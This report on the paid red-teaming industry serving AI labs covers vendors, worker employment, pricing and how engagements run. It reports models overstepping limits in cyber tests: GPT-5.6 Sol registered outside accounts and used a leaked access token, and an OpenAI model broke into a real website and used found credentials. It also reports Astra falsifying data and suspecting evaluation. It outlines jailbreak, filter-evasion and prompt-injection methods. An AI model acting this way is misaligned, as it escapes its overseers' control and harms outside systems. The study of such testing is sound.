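# Red teaming as a paid service for AI labs: who does it, how the workers are employed, and why the work is fragile

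## What does an AI lab buy when it pays for red teaming?

Red teaming means testing a system by trying, as an adversary would, to make it fail or cause harm. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large model or a product that runs on one, and the attack is often just a conversation in which a person writes prompts until the model produces something its developer does not want. AI labs are companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A lab may employ its own red teamers as an in-house team. Labs also pay outsiders to attack their models before and after release, and a number of firms now sell this service.

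*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to US war games in which some of the country's own forces played the enemy, which during the Cold War was the Soviet Union, hence the colour. Computer security borrowed the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems with its permission. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, distinguishes this from the narrower penetration test, because a red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its technology. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018, and after ChatGPT made chatbots a public concern, the term came to mean mainly prompting a model into bad behaviour. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" when people use the name for tests of fairness or ethics.

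The industry's own definition of red teaming is too broad to show what a lab is buying. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines it in *What is Red Teaming?* as a structured process for finding harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. OpenAI used the same wording in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of red teaming, or on how to judge it. A lab that pays for red teaming may therefore be buying any of four different things.

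### Four kinds of work under one name

The most open-ended service a lab buys is a search for failures that nobody has thought to check for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, would sometimes unintentionally reply in an imitation of the user's own voice. Instructions for this sort of work tend to be loose. The red teamer typically hands back the conversations, each with a category and a severity rating, and the lab decides what to do about them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a test that detects when the model's voice drifts from the one OpenAI set.

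Testing safeguards is a narrower job, in which the red teamer tries to get a model to produce what it is supposed to refuse. Before OpenAI released its DALL·E image generator, red teamers got sexually explicit pictures past its filters with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, roughly, descriptions of things that look like the forbidden image without naming it. OpenAI strengthened the filters before the release. The 2026 version of this work looks much more like engineering. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body, not a vendor. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats the safeguards across many requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that reapplied the pattern at every turn of a long task.

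Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, even if its safeguards would normally prevent it. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts on such tests, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic taught the experts how to jailbreak its models and gave them a private interface without the public product's monitoring, because the aim was to measure the model's knowledge of biology. The equivalent in computer security is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Irregular, an outside security firm, has run tests of this type for OpenAI.

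The fourth product is safety training data, the example prompts and answers that teach a model what to refuse and how. The best public account of how it is made is still a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make a chatbot behave badly. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the pairs to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used those scores to train the chatbot. Close to half of the 38,961 attacks it collected (17,739) targeted a single version of the chatbot, because that version's paired replies were the training data for the scoring model. By the project's own measure, models trained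 with the scores became harder to attack as they grew larger, while models without this training did not.

Anthropic did not define "harmful" for the workers and let them decide, so a good deal depends on who the workers are. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, argues that red-teaming datasets define what counts as harm and so shape the guardrails that follow.

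### Why the borders matter

One session can yield several of these products. When an Anthropic crowdworker attacked a model in conversation, the session also produced a measurement of how well the attack worked and a row of training data. Labs also change what they call red teaming. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues used the term for scientists' checks of how well OpenAI's o1 models could write biology protocols. But OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separated this kind of expert probing from red teaming, which it described as stress-testing safeguards and supplying data for evaluations.

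Still, a lab that confuses the four will misread its results. For example, a lab hopes for refusals in a safeguard test, but in a capability test they make the model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals have spoiled. The two tests therefore need different versions of the model. A safeguard test needs the protections switched on, ideally as customers will encounter them. For capability tests, OpenAI has supplied "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful.

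A list of failures is also a poor substitute for a capability measurement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Reports rarely include a baseline for what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. OpenAI's expert probing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent came closer to measuring capability by asking specialists to score how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. But these scores are informed opinions, since nobody observed novices using the model.

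The skill a lab needs and the price it pays depend on the kind of work. For its dataset, Anthropic paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At that rate, wages for all 38,961 attacks would have come to between $58,000 and $74,000. Anthropic knew nothing about the workers' expertise, and for that purpose it did not need to. For a biosecurity evaluation, a lab buys a small number of hours from people who are hard to find, and an attack like the one on GPT-5.5 takes people who can write the tools for it. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, breaking them will take more effort and judging whether an answer is dangerous will take more knowledge.

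Staffing depends on what the lab is buying. Producing training data takes many people for as long as the lab wants examples, while a capability study may need a handful of specialists for a few weeks. Safeguard tests go out of date because the model and its filters keep changing, so a lab has reason to buy them again with each release. This makes it easy for a lab to treat red teaming as something to order when needed.

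### The early history, 2022 and 2023

Outside testing of this kind is recent, and the first projects did not much resemble a vendor industry. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the company began using external experts in early 2022 to test DALL·E 2. It chose them for their knowledge of particular areas, and they documented risks including bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit images. For a project published later in 2022, Anthropic instead recruited several hundred crowdworkers online and did not require special knowledge.

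In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4, which it released the following March. The Frontier Model Forum counts 41 researchers and industry professionals from more than a dozen fields, including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Gillespie and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card (the safety document it publishes with a model), put the number at more than 50 and add that most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the branch of the industry that polices online abuse. The experts had access to early versions of the model and later ones with protections partly in place, so OpenAI could test the protections as it built them.

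In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked models from eight developers at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. According to Singh and colleagues, the organisers set 21 types of vulnerability to look for, scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, and removed enough technical barriers for people with no programming knowledge, including children, to take part. The event was good publicity for the idea that outsiders could find problems, but it had obvious limits as a way to staff regular tests. Gillespie and colleagues point out that such unpaid work takes great effort to organise and has no clear way to grow, and that any use of the findings depends on the companies' goodwill. They saw the labour moving to outside vendors of data work, often overseas.

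### Why labs go outside

Labs give several reasons for using outsiders, of which missing expertise is the most convincing. No lab employs specialists in every region's politics and every branch of medicine or weapons science, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may also lack the necessary data in highly specialised or classified areas. Outsiders can also notice problems that a model's builders miss because the builders share assumptions about how it behaves. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation".

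A lab also buys public credibility, which is a more awkward reason to pay. Ahmad and colleagues argue that independent experts make results more trustworthy by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". But the lab chooses the experts and usually offers to pay them, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish. OpenAI states that payment never depends on the results, but a firm that relies on such work for its income still has an interest in winning the next contract. Gillespie and colleagues cite critics who call the whole exercise "security theater".

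The remaining reason is capacity. Ahmad and colleagues don't list it among the goals of external red teaming, though they acknowledge that external red teaming takes a lot of time and money. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teams are expensive, that smaller companies may be unable to maintain one, and that outsourcing data work is a way to cut labour costs. Automated red teaming, which uses software or AI models to generate and score attacks, does some of the work. As of late 2024, OpenAI found that such systems could produce many attacks but tended either to repeat known ones or to invent new ones that failed, so it kept using people as well. Capacity probably explains most purchases of safety training data, since a lab gains little credibility from having outsiders write the examples.

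### From the lab to the worker

A vendor is a firm that sells red teaming or related work to an AI lab. It sells this work as an engagement, which is one contracted piece of testing with a scope, a period and a deliverable (OpenAI calls it a "campaign"). Vendors range from security companies to data-labelling businesses, and they may or may not employ the people who do the testing.

An organization that does not employ its red teamers directly may get them from a staffing agency, a firm that formally employs workers and places them with a client, who directs their daily work. Some agencies only run the payroll and carry an employer's legal duties for workers the client has found, a role called employer of record. Other red teamers are independent contractors, who are self-employed, earn by the hour or by the task, and lack an employee's legal protections. Many contractors find work through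 a work platform, a website that offers paid tasks. Anthropic used Mechanical Turk this way in 2022, and Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, is a later example of such a platform.

A contingent worker is anyone a company engages for a limited time or task who is not on the permanent staff of the company directing the work. The term covers platform contractors as well as agency workers, who are employed by an agency but have no permanent job at the company directing their work.

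Some purchases involve only some of these links. The GPT-4 experts dealt directly with OpenAI, and Anthropic's crowdworkers had only a platform between them and the lab. In the longest chain, the lab pays a vendor, the vendor pays an agency and the agency pays the worker, who may have no contract with the lab. Gillespie and colleagues warn that passing work down this way, especially in small pieces to people in many countries, makes it harder to trace who did it and harder for those people to claim labour law protections.

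## Who sells red teaming to AI labs?

Several very different kinds of vendor sell red teaming to AI labs. Some pay large numbers of people by the hour or by the task to write attacks. Others have a small staff of security researchers and sell their time, their software or a private set of tests. General security consultancies also do the work, alongside jobs for other industries, and some experts work with a lab independently. Non-profit organisations and government institutes test the same models, sometimes without charging the lab.

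System cards are the best public record of the trade because labs name many of their outside testers in them. But the record is lopsided, since naming a respected specialist makes a result more credible, while labs have little reason to name a company that supplied a few hundred people to type prompts.

### Data-labour companies

Data-labour companies recruit people to write, rate and correct the material that models learn from. The best-known American ones are Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Red teaming is close to their main business, because people make safety training data in much the same way as these companies' other products. A company that already has workers, a website for handing out tasks and a way to check quality needs little new equipment to take an order for attacks. It mainly sells labour capacity, but for harder subjects it can recruit people with particular qualifications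 and charge more.

Labs disclose very little about these purchases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, includes one paragraph under the heading "Crowd workers". Anthropic writes there that it uses "data work platforms" to find people to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. It adds that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe working practices, and that its procurement contracts contain wellness standards for the workers. It does not name the platforms or give the number of workers, their countries, their hours or their pay.

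Crowd work of the kind Anthropic bought in 2022 still goes on, but the public now knows less about it. Ganguli and colleagues reported how many people took part and how much they were paid for a set of conversations. Four years later, Anthropic offers an assurance about its suppliers' standards, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing who the suppliers are.

### Specialist AI-security firms

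Anthropic says more about the specialists it hires, naming three contractors that tried to break Opus 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of Anthropic's example tasks, using a prompt written for that task alone. It found no new universal jailbreak. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours trying various techniques and completed none of the tasks, and its automated attacker had not succeeded either when Anthropic published the card. Gray Swan supplied only an automated attacker, which made 150 attempts per task and failed each time. Anthropic was mostly buying people's time from Trajectory Labs, while Gray Swan sold it the use of software.

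Gray Swan also has a reusable collection of attacks from its public competitions, in which people try to hijack AI agents through prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and other model developers turned one of these competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with 1,130 of the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions. Contestants, whom Gray Swan does not need to employ, do most of the work behind this product.

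Anthropic and OpenAI each reported a flattering result. Anthropic estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI put the figure at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The labs used different sets of attacks, so the scores for Opus 5 and Astra cannot be compared. Sol's two scores show how much the result depends on the attacks used, even when the same vendor is behind both versions of the test.

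Irregular, which calls itself a frontier AI security lab, has also worked for both companies. Its main product is a stock of simulated and real targets for a model to attack. One suite, CyScenarioBench, has the model carry out a long operation against a simulated network, with defences that respond and employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular keeps the suite private so that the answers don't leak into training data. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on nine of the suite's challenges, while Irregular itself tested Astra on this suite and two others. In FrontierCyber, the largest of the three, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", though Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

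A red teaming firm that sells to rival labs can spread the cost of building tests across them, but one mistake can damage its standing with much of its market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its supplier Irregular that had left test systems connected to the internet. This is Anthropic's account and doesn't necessarily settle how the two companies should share the blame, but it meant that a large client had publicly linked a small supplier to a security failure.

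Many other security firms do similar work, but their links to the labs are harder to establish. Dina (2026) reported in *Schwartz* that Alice, a firm headed by Noam Schwartz, red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere, another AI developer. Anthropic does not include Alice among the three contractors it lists for Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Alice may have tested another model or another kind of risk, but its absence is a reason not to treat a system card as a complete list of a lab's suppliers. Anthropic's list also omits Haize Labs and Virtue AI, which sell adversarial testing too.

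A published test also doesn't prove that a lab hired the tester. Anyone can attack a released model without the developer's invitation, and a striking success rate is good advertising for a young security firm. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* cites tests of GPT-5 by the security firms SPLX and NeuralTrust, in which 89% of attacks succeeded at first and fewer than 1% did after two weeks of patching.

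### Consultancies, individual experts and bounties

For a general security consultancy, an AI lab may be one client among many. ControlPlane, which has offices in London, New York, Melbourne and Auckland, also names as clients Verisign, which runs part of the internet's address system, and LMAX Group, which operates financial exchanges. *OpenAI*, a case study on ControlPlane's website, reports that one employee, Torin van den Bulk, tested GPT-4o and three later OpenAI products: Operator, which controls a web browser, the small reasoning model o3-mini, and the research assistant Deep Research. ControlPlane gives no price.

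In its case study, ControlPlane credits its participation with speeding up OpenAI's fixes, but most of the results it lists come from OpenAI's own system cards and reflect the work of many people. More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries tested GPT-4o, for example. ControlPlane also refers readers to the OpenAI Red Teaming Network, OpenAI's pool of outside experts, so the arrangement may have been closer to one expert joining a group than to a consultancy sending in a team. Being able to show OpenAI as a client was probably worth more to the firm than the fee.

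Other experts help a lab build its tests without attacking the model. For Astra's biology evaluation, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write up laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then to invent realistic mistakes for a model to diagnose. This produced 52 protocols and 156 questions. Another 12 PhD experts answered the questions so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. The companies Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio also contributed. Dyno developed a test about packaging genes into viruses, and Velocity provided unpublished laboratory measurements of a human protein. OpenAI doesn't say on what terms it obtained any of this. The people who can write such tests are often the ones a lab would want for expert red teaming, so both jobs depend on the same small group.

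Under a bounty scheme, a lab pays testers for successful attacks, not for the hours they spend looking for them. Anthropic lists a bug bounty programme among its protections for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Bounties cost the lab little when its safeguards hold, but they are a poor way to cover all the dull cases, since nobody earns anything by showing that an attack does not work.

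### Who pays non-profits and government institutes

OpenAI repeatedly mentions three research organisations in its documents. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. SecureBio, also a non-profit, studies catastrophic biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage by models. Their work resembles that of specialist firms. For example, SecureBio wrote 322 virology questions that OpenAI uses in its own evaluations, much as Anthropic uses Irregular's private suite.

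A lab may or may not have paid a non-profit assessor for its work. OpenAI offers compensation to all its third-party assessors, either as direct payment or through subsidies such as API credits, which cover the cost of using its models. The offer therefore applies to the non-profits METR and SecureBio as well as the company Irregular, all of which OpenAI named as assessors of GPT-5. Some assessors decline, "depending on their organizational philosophy", but OpenAI does not identify them. An organisation that declines has to pay its staff from donations, grants or other work, and it still depends on the lab for access to the model before release.

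Outside evaluators can get little access, as Apollo did with Astra. It had three days to test the model, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read on only two of them. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs of one test, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI printed that view in the launch document for its new flagship, which suggests that outside evaluators can sometimes get discouraging opinions published.

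Governments pay for the other large source of outside testing, through Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the British institute says its two purposes are to help governments understand AI risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. Both bodies work with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements. OpenAI's account of the work, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), mentions no fee.

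The institutes gave OpenAI expertise that a lab would otherwise have to buy at market rates, if it could find it. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI itself to take control of the computer systems the agent was using, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In return, the institutes received access to unreleased models, internal policies and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

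A serious weakness of this public alternative is that the lab controls the access and the timetable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the British institute needed only six hours of expert work to find its universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the institute could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI based its assurance that it did on external red-teaming campaigns that OpenAI itself had organised.

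### Named testers, 2025 and 2026

The table lists outside testers of models released by OpenAI and Anthropic. Most entries come from the labs' system cards and their posts about external testing. The GPT-5.5 entry comes from Transformer, and the ControlPlane entry comes from the firm itself. The table excludes academic groups whose public benchmarks the labs ran themselves.

| Lab and model | Outside tester | Type | Subject of the test |
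| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Operator, o3-mini, Deep Research (early 2025) | Torin van den Bulk of ControlPlane | Consultancy | Prompt injection, misuse of tools, evading refusals |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | CAISI | Government | Security flaws in the product |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Government | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Non-profit | Ability to complete long tasks alone |
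| | SecureBio | Non-profit | Virology knowledge |
| | Irregular | Specialist firm | Cyberattack capability |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 (August 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Government | Safeguards against biological misuse |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 (April 2026), from Transformer | UK AI Security Institute | Government | Cyberattack capability and safeguards |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Trajectory Labs | Specialist firm | Cyber safeguards |
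| | 10a Labs | Specialist firm | Cyber safeguards |
| | Gray Swan | Specialist firm | Cyber safeguards, prompt injection |
| | Irregular (benchmark only) | Specialist firm | Cyberattack capability |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Government | Cyberattack capability, alignment |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Gray Swan | Specialist firm | Prompt injection |
| | Irregular | Specialist firm | Cyberattack capability |
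| | SecureBio | Non-profit | Biological capability and safeguards |
| | Apollo Research | Research organisation | Deception and sabotage |
| | UK AI Security Institute | Government | Sabotage, attacks outside the assigned task |
| | Four unnamed private organisations | Not disclosed | Jailbreaks |

Irregular, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute appear as outside testers for both labs' 2026 models, so a good part of the outside evidence comes from the same few teams. This gives the results some consistency but also exposes both labs to the same blind spots. The subjects tested are mainly cyberattacks and biology, which may reflect the labs' published risk thresholds more than the full range of harm in ordinary use, such as harassment, bad medical advice or bias.

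### What the labs leave out

No data-labour company appears in the table. Anthropic acknowledges in general terms that platform workers do adversarial testing, but the Opus 5 card reports only that 10a Labs spent about 16 hours, not how long the crowd workers spent. OpenAI writes that it tested Astra on difficult requests drawn partly from "adversarial human red-teaming", but it doesn't identify the red-teamers. These people may do most of the work by hours, but there is too little published information to tell.

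Labs also leave some specialists unnamed. OpenAI describes the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra as long-standing partners that it has used for several launches, and reports that none found a jailbreak meeting its severity criteria. If OpenAI named them, outsiders could judge their experience or check whether they earn most of their income from OpenAI. Anthropic names firms that do comparable work, although secrecy may have some security value, since a firm that holds working jailbreaks for a leading model is an obvious target for thieves.

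Prices for red teaming are not public, partly because of confidentiality clauses. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with assessors, and they show that the terms are confidential. A supplier that disclosed its fee would probably break its contract.

Labs could also give a better idea of scale, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a breakdown by firm of everything it bought. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025, but that total combines internal and external work. Anthropic gives hours for two firms and says it ran most of Opus 5's evaluations in-house.

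### Size, price and dependence on a few clients

The most reliable figures for the industry are for fundraising, and they do not measure how much red teaming the firms sell. Dina reported in August 2026 that Alice had raised $140 million at a disputed valuation, in a round led by the investment firm Apax Digital. A few days later, Arghire (2026) reported on another round in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. HiddenLayer, a security company in Austin, mainly serves companies that use AI, and it plans to spend the money on protecting systems while they run, including AI coding agents. Far more companies use AI than develop frontier models, so investors' enthusiasm for AI security is weak evidence that labs are spending heavily on outside red teamers.

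Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are private and do not publish full accounts. Even a reliable revenue figure for one of them would cover all its data work, so it would not show how much comes from red teaming.

The hours Anthropic published allow a rough estimate of what one safeguard test might cost. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs together spent about 116 hours on Opus 5, just under three working weeks for one person. At $500 an hour, an illustrative rate that no one has reported, the bill would be $58,000. A firm would need about 2,400 such jobs to take in as much as Alice raised in one funding round. The real fees may be well above this, because the published hours may leave out preparation, reporting and access to the firms' software. But even if fees were ten times higher, testing safeguards for a few labs would be a small business.

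A data-labour company, by contrast, earns more revenue as it puts more people to work, and its gross margin is the gap between what the lab pays it and what it pays the workers. It has to check the work and find more workers when a large order comes in, but each order needs relatively little new thinking. It also has few customers, since only a handful of developers buy human-written training data on a large scale. This leaves it exposed when customers cut back, as other labs did with Scale AI after Meta invested in it in 2025.

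A specialist firm needs fewer people than a labour supplier, and they are harder to replace. Much of its cost goes into building a test suite or an automated attacker, which it can reuse for a second client at little extra expense. This should give it better margins, but its products become obsolete quickly. Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark it used to report, after Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped cybersecurity tests for the same reason. A firm like Irregular therefore has to keep investing in harder tests to have anything to sell for the next model.

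Specialists also compete with the labs' own software. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated red teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Its internal red teamers could also read the model's reasoning and OpenAI's safeguard policies, which ordinary outsiders cannot. Anthropic has an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model per attempt and go back to try another approach when a filter blocks it. An outside firm has to offer skills or independence that the labs' own tools lack, and a lab can decide at each release whether these are still worth paying for.

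Consultancies and individual experts are the least exposed to losing a lab's business, because they usually have other work. If OpenAI stopped calling on Torin van den Bulk of ControlPlane, the consultancy would still have work from banks and internet companies. But a consultant with other clients may not be free for the few days between a model's completion and its launch. METR and SecureBio can fall back on donors or grants, but an evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can only test those already available to the public.

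## How does an engagement run, from contract to report?

An engagement starts when a lab decides it needs one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades labs' published safety policies, quotes a policy that promises outside testing of safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing" and if good testers are available. Under a policy like this, the lab that buys the test also decides whether it is necessary. The quoted policy scored 25% on having third parties replicate evaluations.

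Outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement so that the lab can show them confidential material. A 2024 OpenAI white paper by Ahmad and colleagues gives the fullest public description of what happens next. OpenAI picks testers to suit the risks it wants to examine, decides which version of the model they will get, gives them an interface and instructions, and afterwards turns their findings into policies and tests. The paper is OpenAI's description of its own practice, from a time when most tests still treated a model as a chatbot that answers questions. Documents from 2025 and 2026, most of them also from OpenAI, show what has changed.

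### Scope and threat model

OpenAI's staff begin with threat modelling, a structured way of working out what could go wrong and which risks matter most. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking of each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Staff consider where the new model is likely to be more capable, which content caused trouble before, and how people will probably use the product. They draw up the first list of areas to test because they have seen the early test results, and outside experts can then narrow or widen it.

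The questions differ a lot in difficulty. For violence and self-harm, the tester mainly checks whether the model refuses. For the natural sciences, the tester has to judge whether the model makes a dangerous task faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise, which requires knowing how people do it now. In law and medicine, testers also look for invented facts and overconfident answers, which can hurt users even when no one is attacking the model.

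By 2026 some scopes were much tighter. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes outside campaigns on biological and cyber misuse that used set prompts, with rubrics (scoring guides) for judging the answers. OpenAI supplied some of the biological prompts and rubrics itself. The universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in the same model worked on a list of malicious requests from OpenAI. A fixed list lets the lab put the same requests to each new configuration and see whether a fix has held, but it reveals little about dangers that OpenAI left off the list.

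When the model is an agent that can use a computer, the scope must also include which systems the agent may touch. On 25 July 2026 the UK institute began a test in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. It allowed them to use the live internet, as a human attacker would, and told them which networks were in bounds, but it didn't explain what they could and couldn't do online. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, Sol registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

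Irregular meant to run its test without an internet connection and told the models they had none, but a configuration error connected them. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, so an OpenAI model broke into a real website, found login details and used them. Irregular paused the tests and informed OpenAI. OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, including terms that chatbot tests had hardly needed on internet access, the handling of credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and how to report incidents.

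### Choosing the testers

The threat model largely decides who gets the work. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, experience with misinformation and bias was more useful. Ahmad and colleagues also consider testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. An internal red team may go first to give the outside testers a baseline and some idea of where to look. It may also do all the testing if legal problems or trade secrets make it impractical to bring in outside testers.

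Because the lab chooses whom to invite, some people are rarely included. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research finding that auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places and that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented in evaluations of AI's social impact.

An invitation to test a model can also be valuable in itself. Testers often have research or business interests of their own, and seeing a model early may give them an unfair advantage over competitors. In their white paper, Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red teaming, as "picking early winners". They acknowledge that it needs attention but don't propose a remedy.

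### Which version they get, and when

Labs typically assess a model's capabilities first and its protections second, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025). The labs' own teams do this work, and outsiders can support either stage. Ahmad and colleagues describe four kinds of access, each with a drawback.

| Version | What it is good for | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early snapshot without protections | Learning about raw capabilities in time to influence later training | Harder to use, often less capable than the finished model, and may need separate engineering |
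| Unreleased model with some protections | Testing refusals while the lab can still change them | Safety differs from that of the final product |
| Unreleased model with its own protections and those of the surrounding system | Testing filters as well as refusals | May lack the enforcement and detection that apply to real customers |
| Released product | Testing everything a customer would meet | The public already has access when the findings arrive |

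Early testing gives the lab time to act on the findings, but the model may change so much that they no longer apply. Later testing is more realistic but leaves less time for fixes.

SecureBio's work on GPT-5 came late. OpenAI's system card labels the ordinary version that SecureBio tested with the date 13 July 2025 and the helpful-only version with 26 July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, so SecureBio had at most 25 days with the ordinary version and 12 with the helpful-only version before launch. In that time it ran each evaluation ten times and did manual red teaming on selected hazardous topics. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent and long-form evaluations, so the capability results for those come from the helpful-only version.

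OpenAI gave the American and British government institutes two versions each of GPT-5.5, one close to the launch model and one that refused less often. The American experts tested the model's cyber skills on the first version and used the second when the first refused. The British institute could not verify OpenAI's repaired safeguards, and OpenAI attributes this to a configuration issue in the version it supplied.

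Results also depend on how much computing testers use. For an agent, they set a limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in one of the UK institute's cyber tests improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the higher limit. It recommends treating such scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. OpenAI compensates some assessors with credits for using its models, so a contract that provides few credits could in principle make a model look safer than it is.

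*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators get deep access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, and that the two sides agree on access rights before the review begins. This would make it harder for a lab to restrict access after the evaluators found something worrying. The lab would also benefit, because it could specify its security requirements in advance.

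### Instructions, interface and grading

OpenAI's instructions may describe the model's known strengths and limits, the safeguards already in place, the risks to focus on and how to record results. Structured campaigns also have set domains, threat models and a format for the findings.

The interface also affects what testers find. A direct software connection (an API) lets them automate many attacks, while the ordinary product is better for finding out what a customer would encounter. In the fourth phase of testing GPT-4o, red teamers talked to the model in real time through the iPhone app, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms that show several answers to the same prompt side by side.

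Ahmad and colleagues want testers to record the conversation, the category, the severity rating and how they decided on the rating. The lab needs to know whether "high" means that the answer was offensive or that its instructions would work.

In tests of o3-mini, raters compared answers instead. ControlPlane describes how red teamers attacked anonymised versions of the model alongside GPT-4o and the o1 models. The red teamers, their peers and outside raters then judged how safe the answers were, and a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model turned the judgments into scores. It gives each AI model a positive strength *s* and estimates the chance that raters prefer A to B as *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). If A has twice B's strength, it should be preferred in two comparisons out of three. Raters don't have to agree on what counts as severe, provided they can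 tell which answer is worse. However, the method only ranks the models against each other, so a dangerous model can still rank first if the others are worse.

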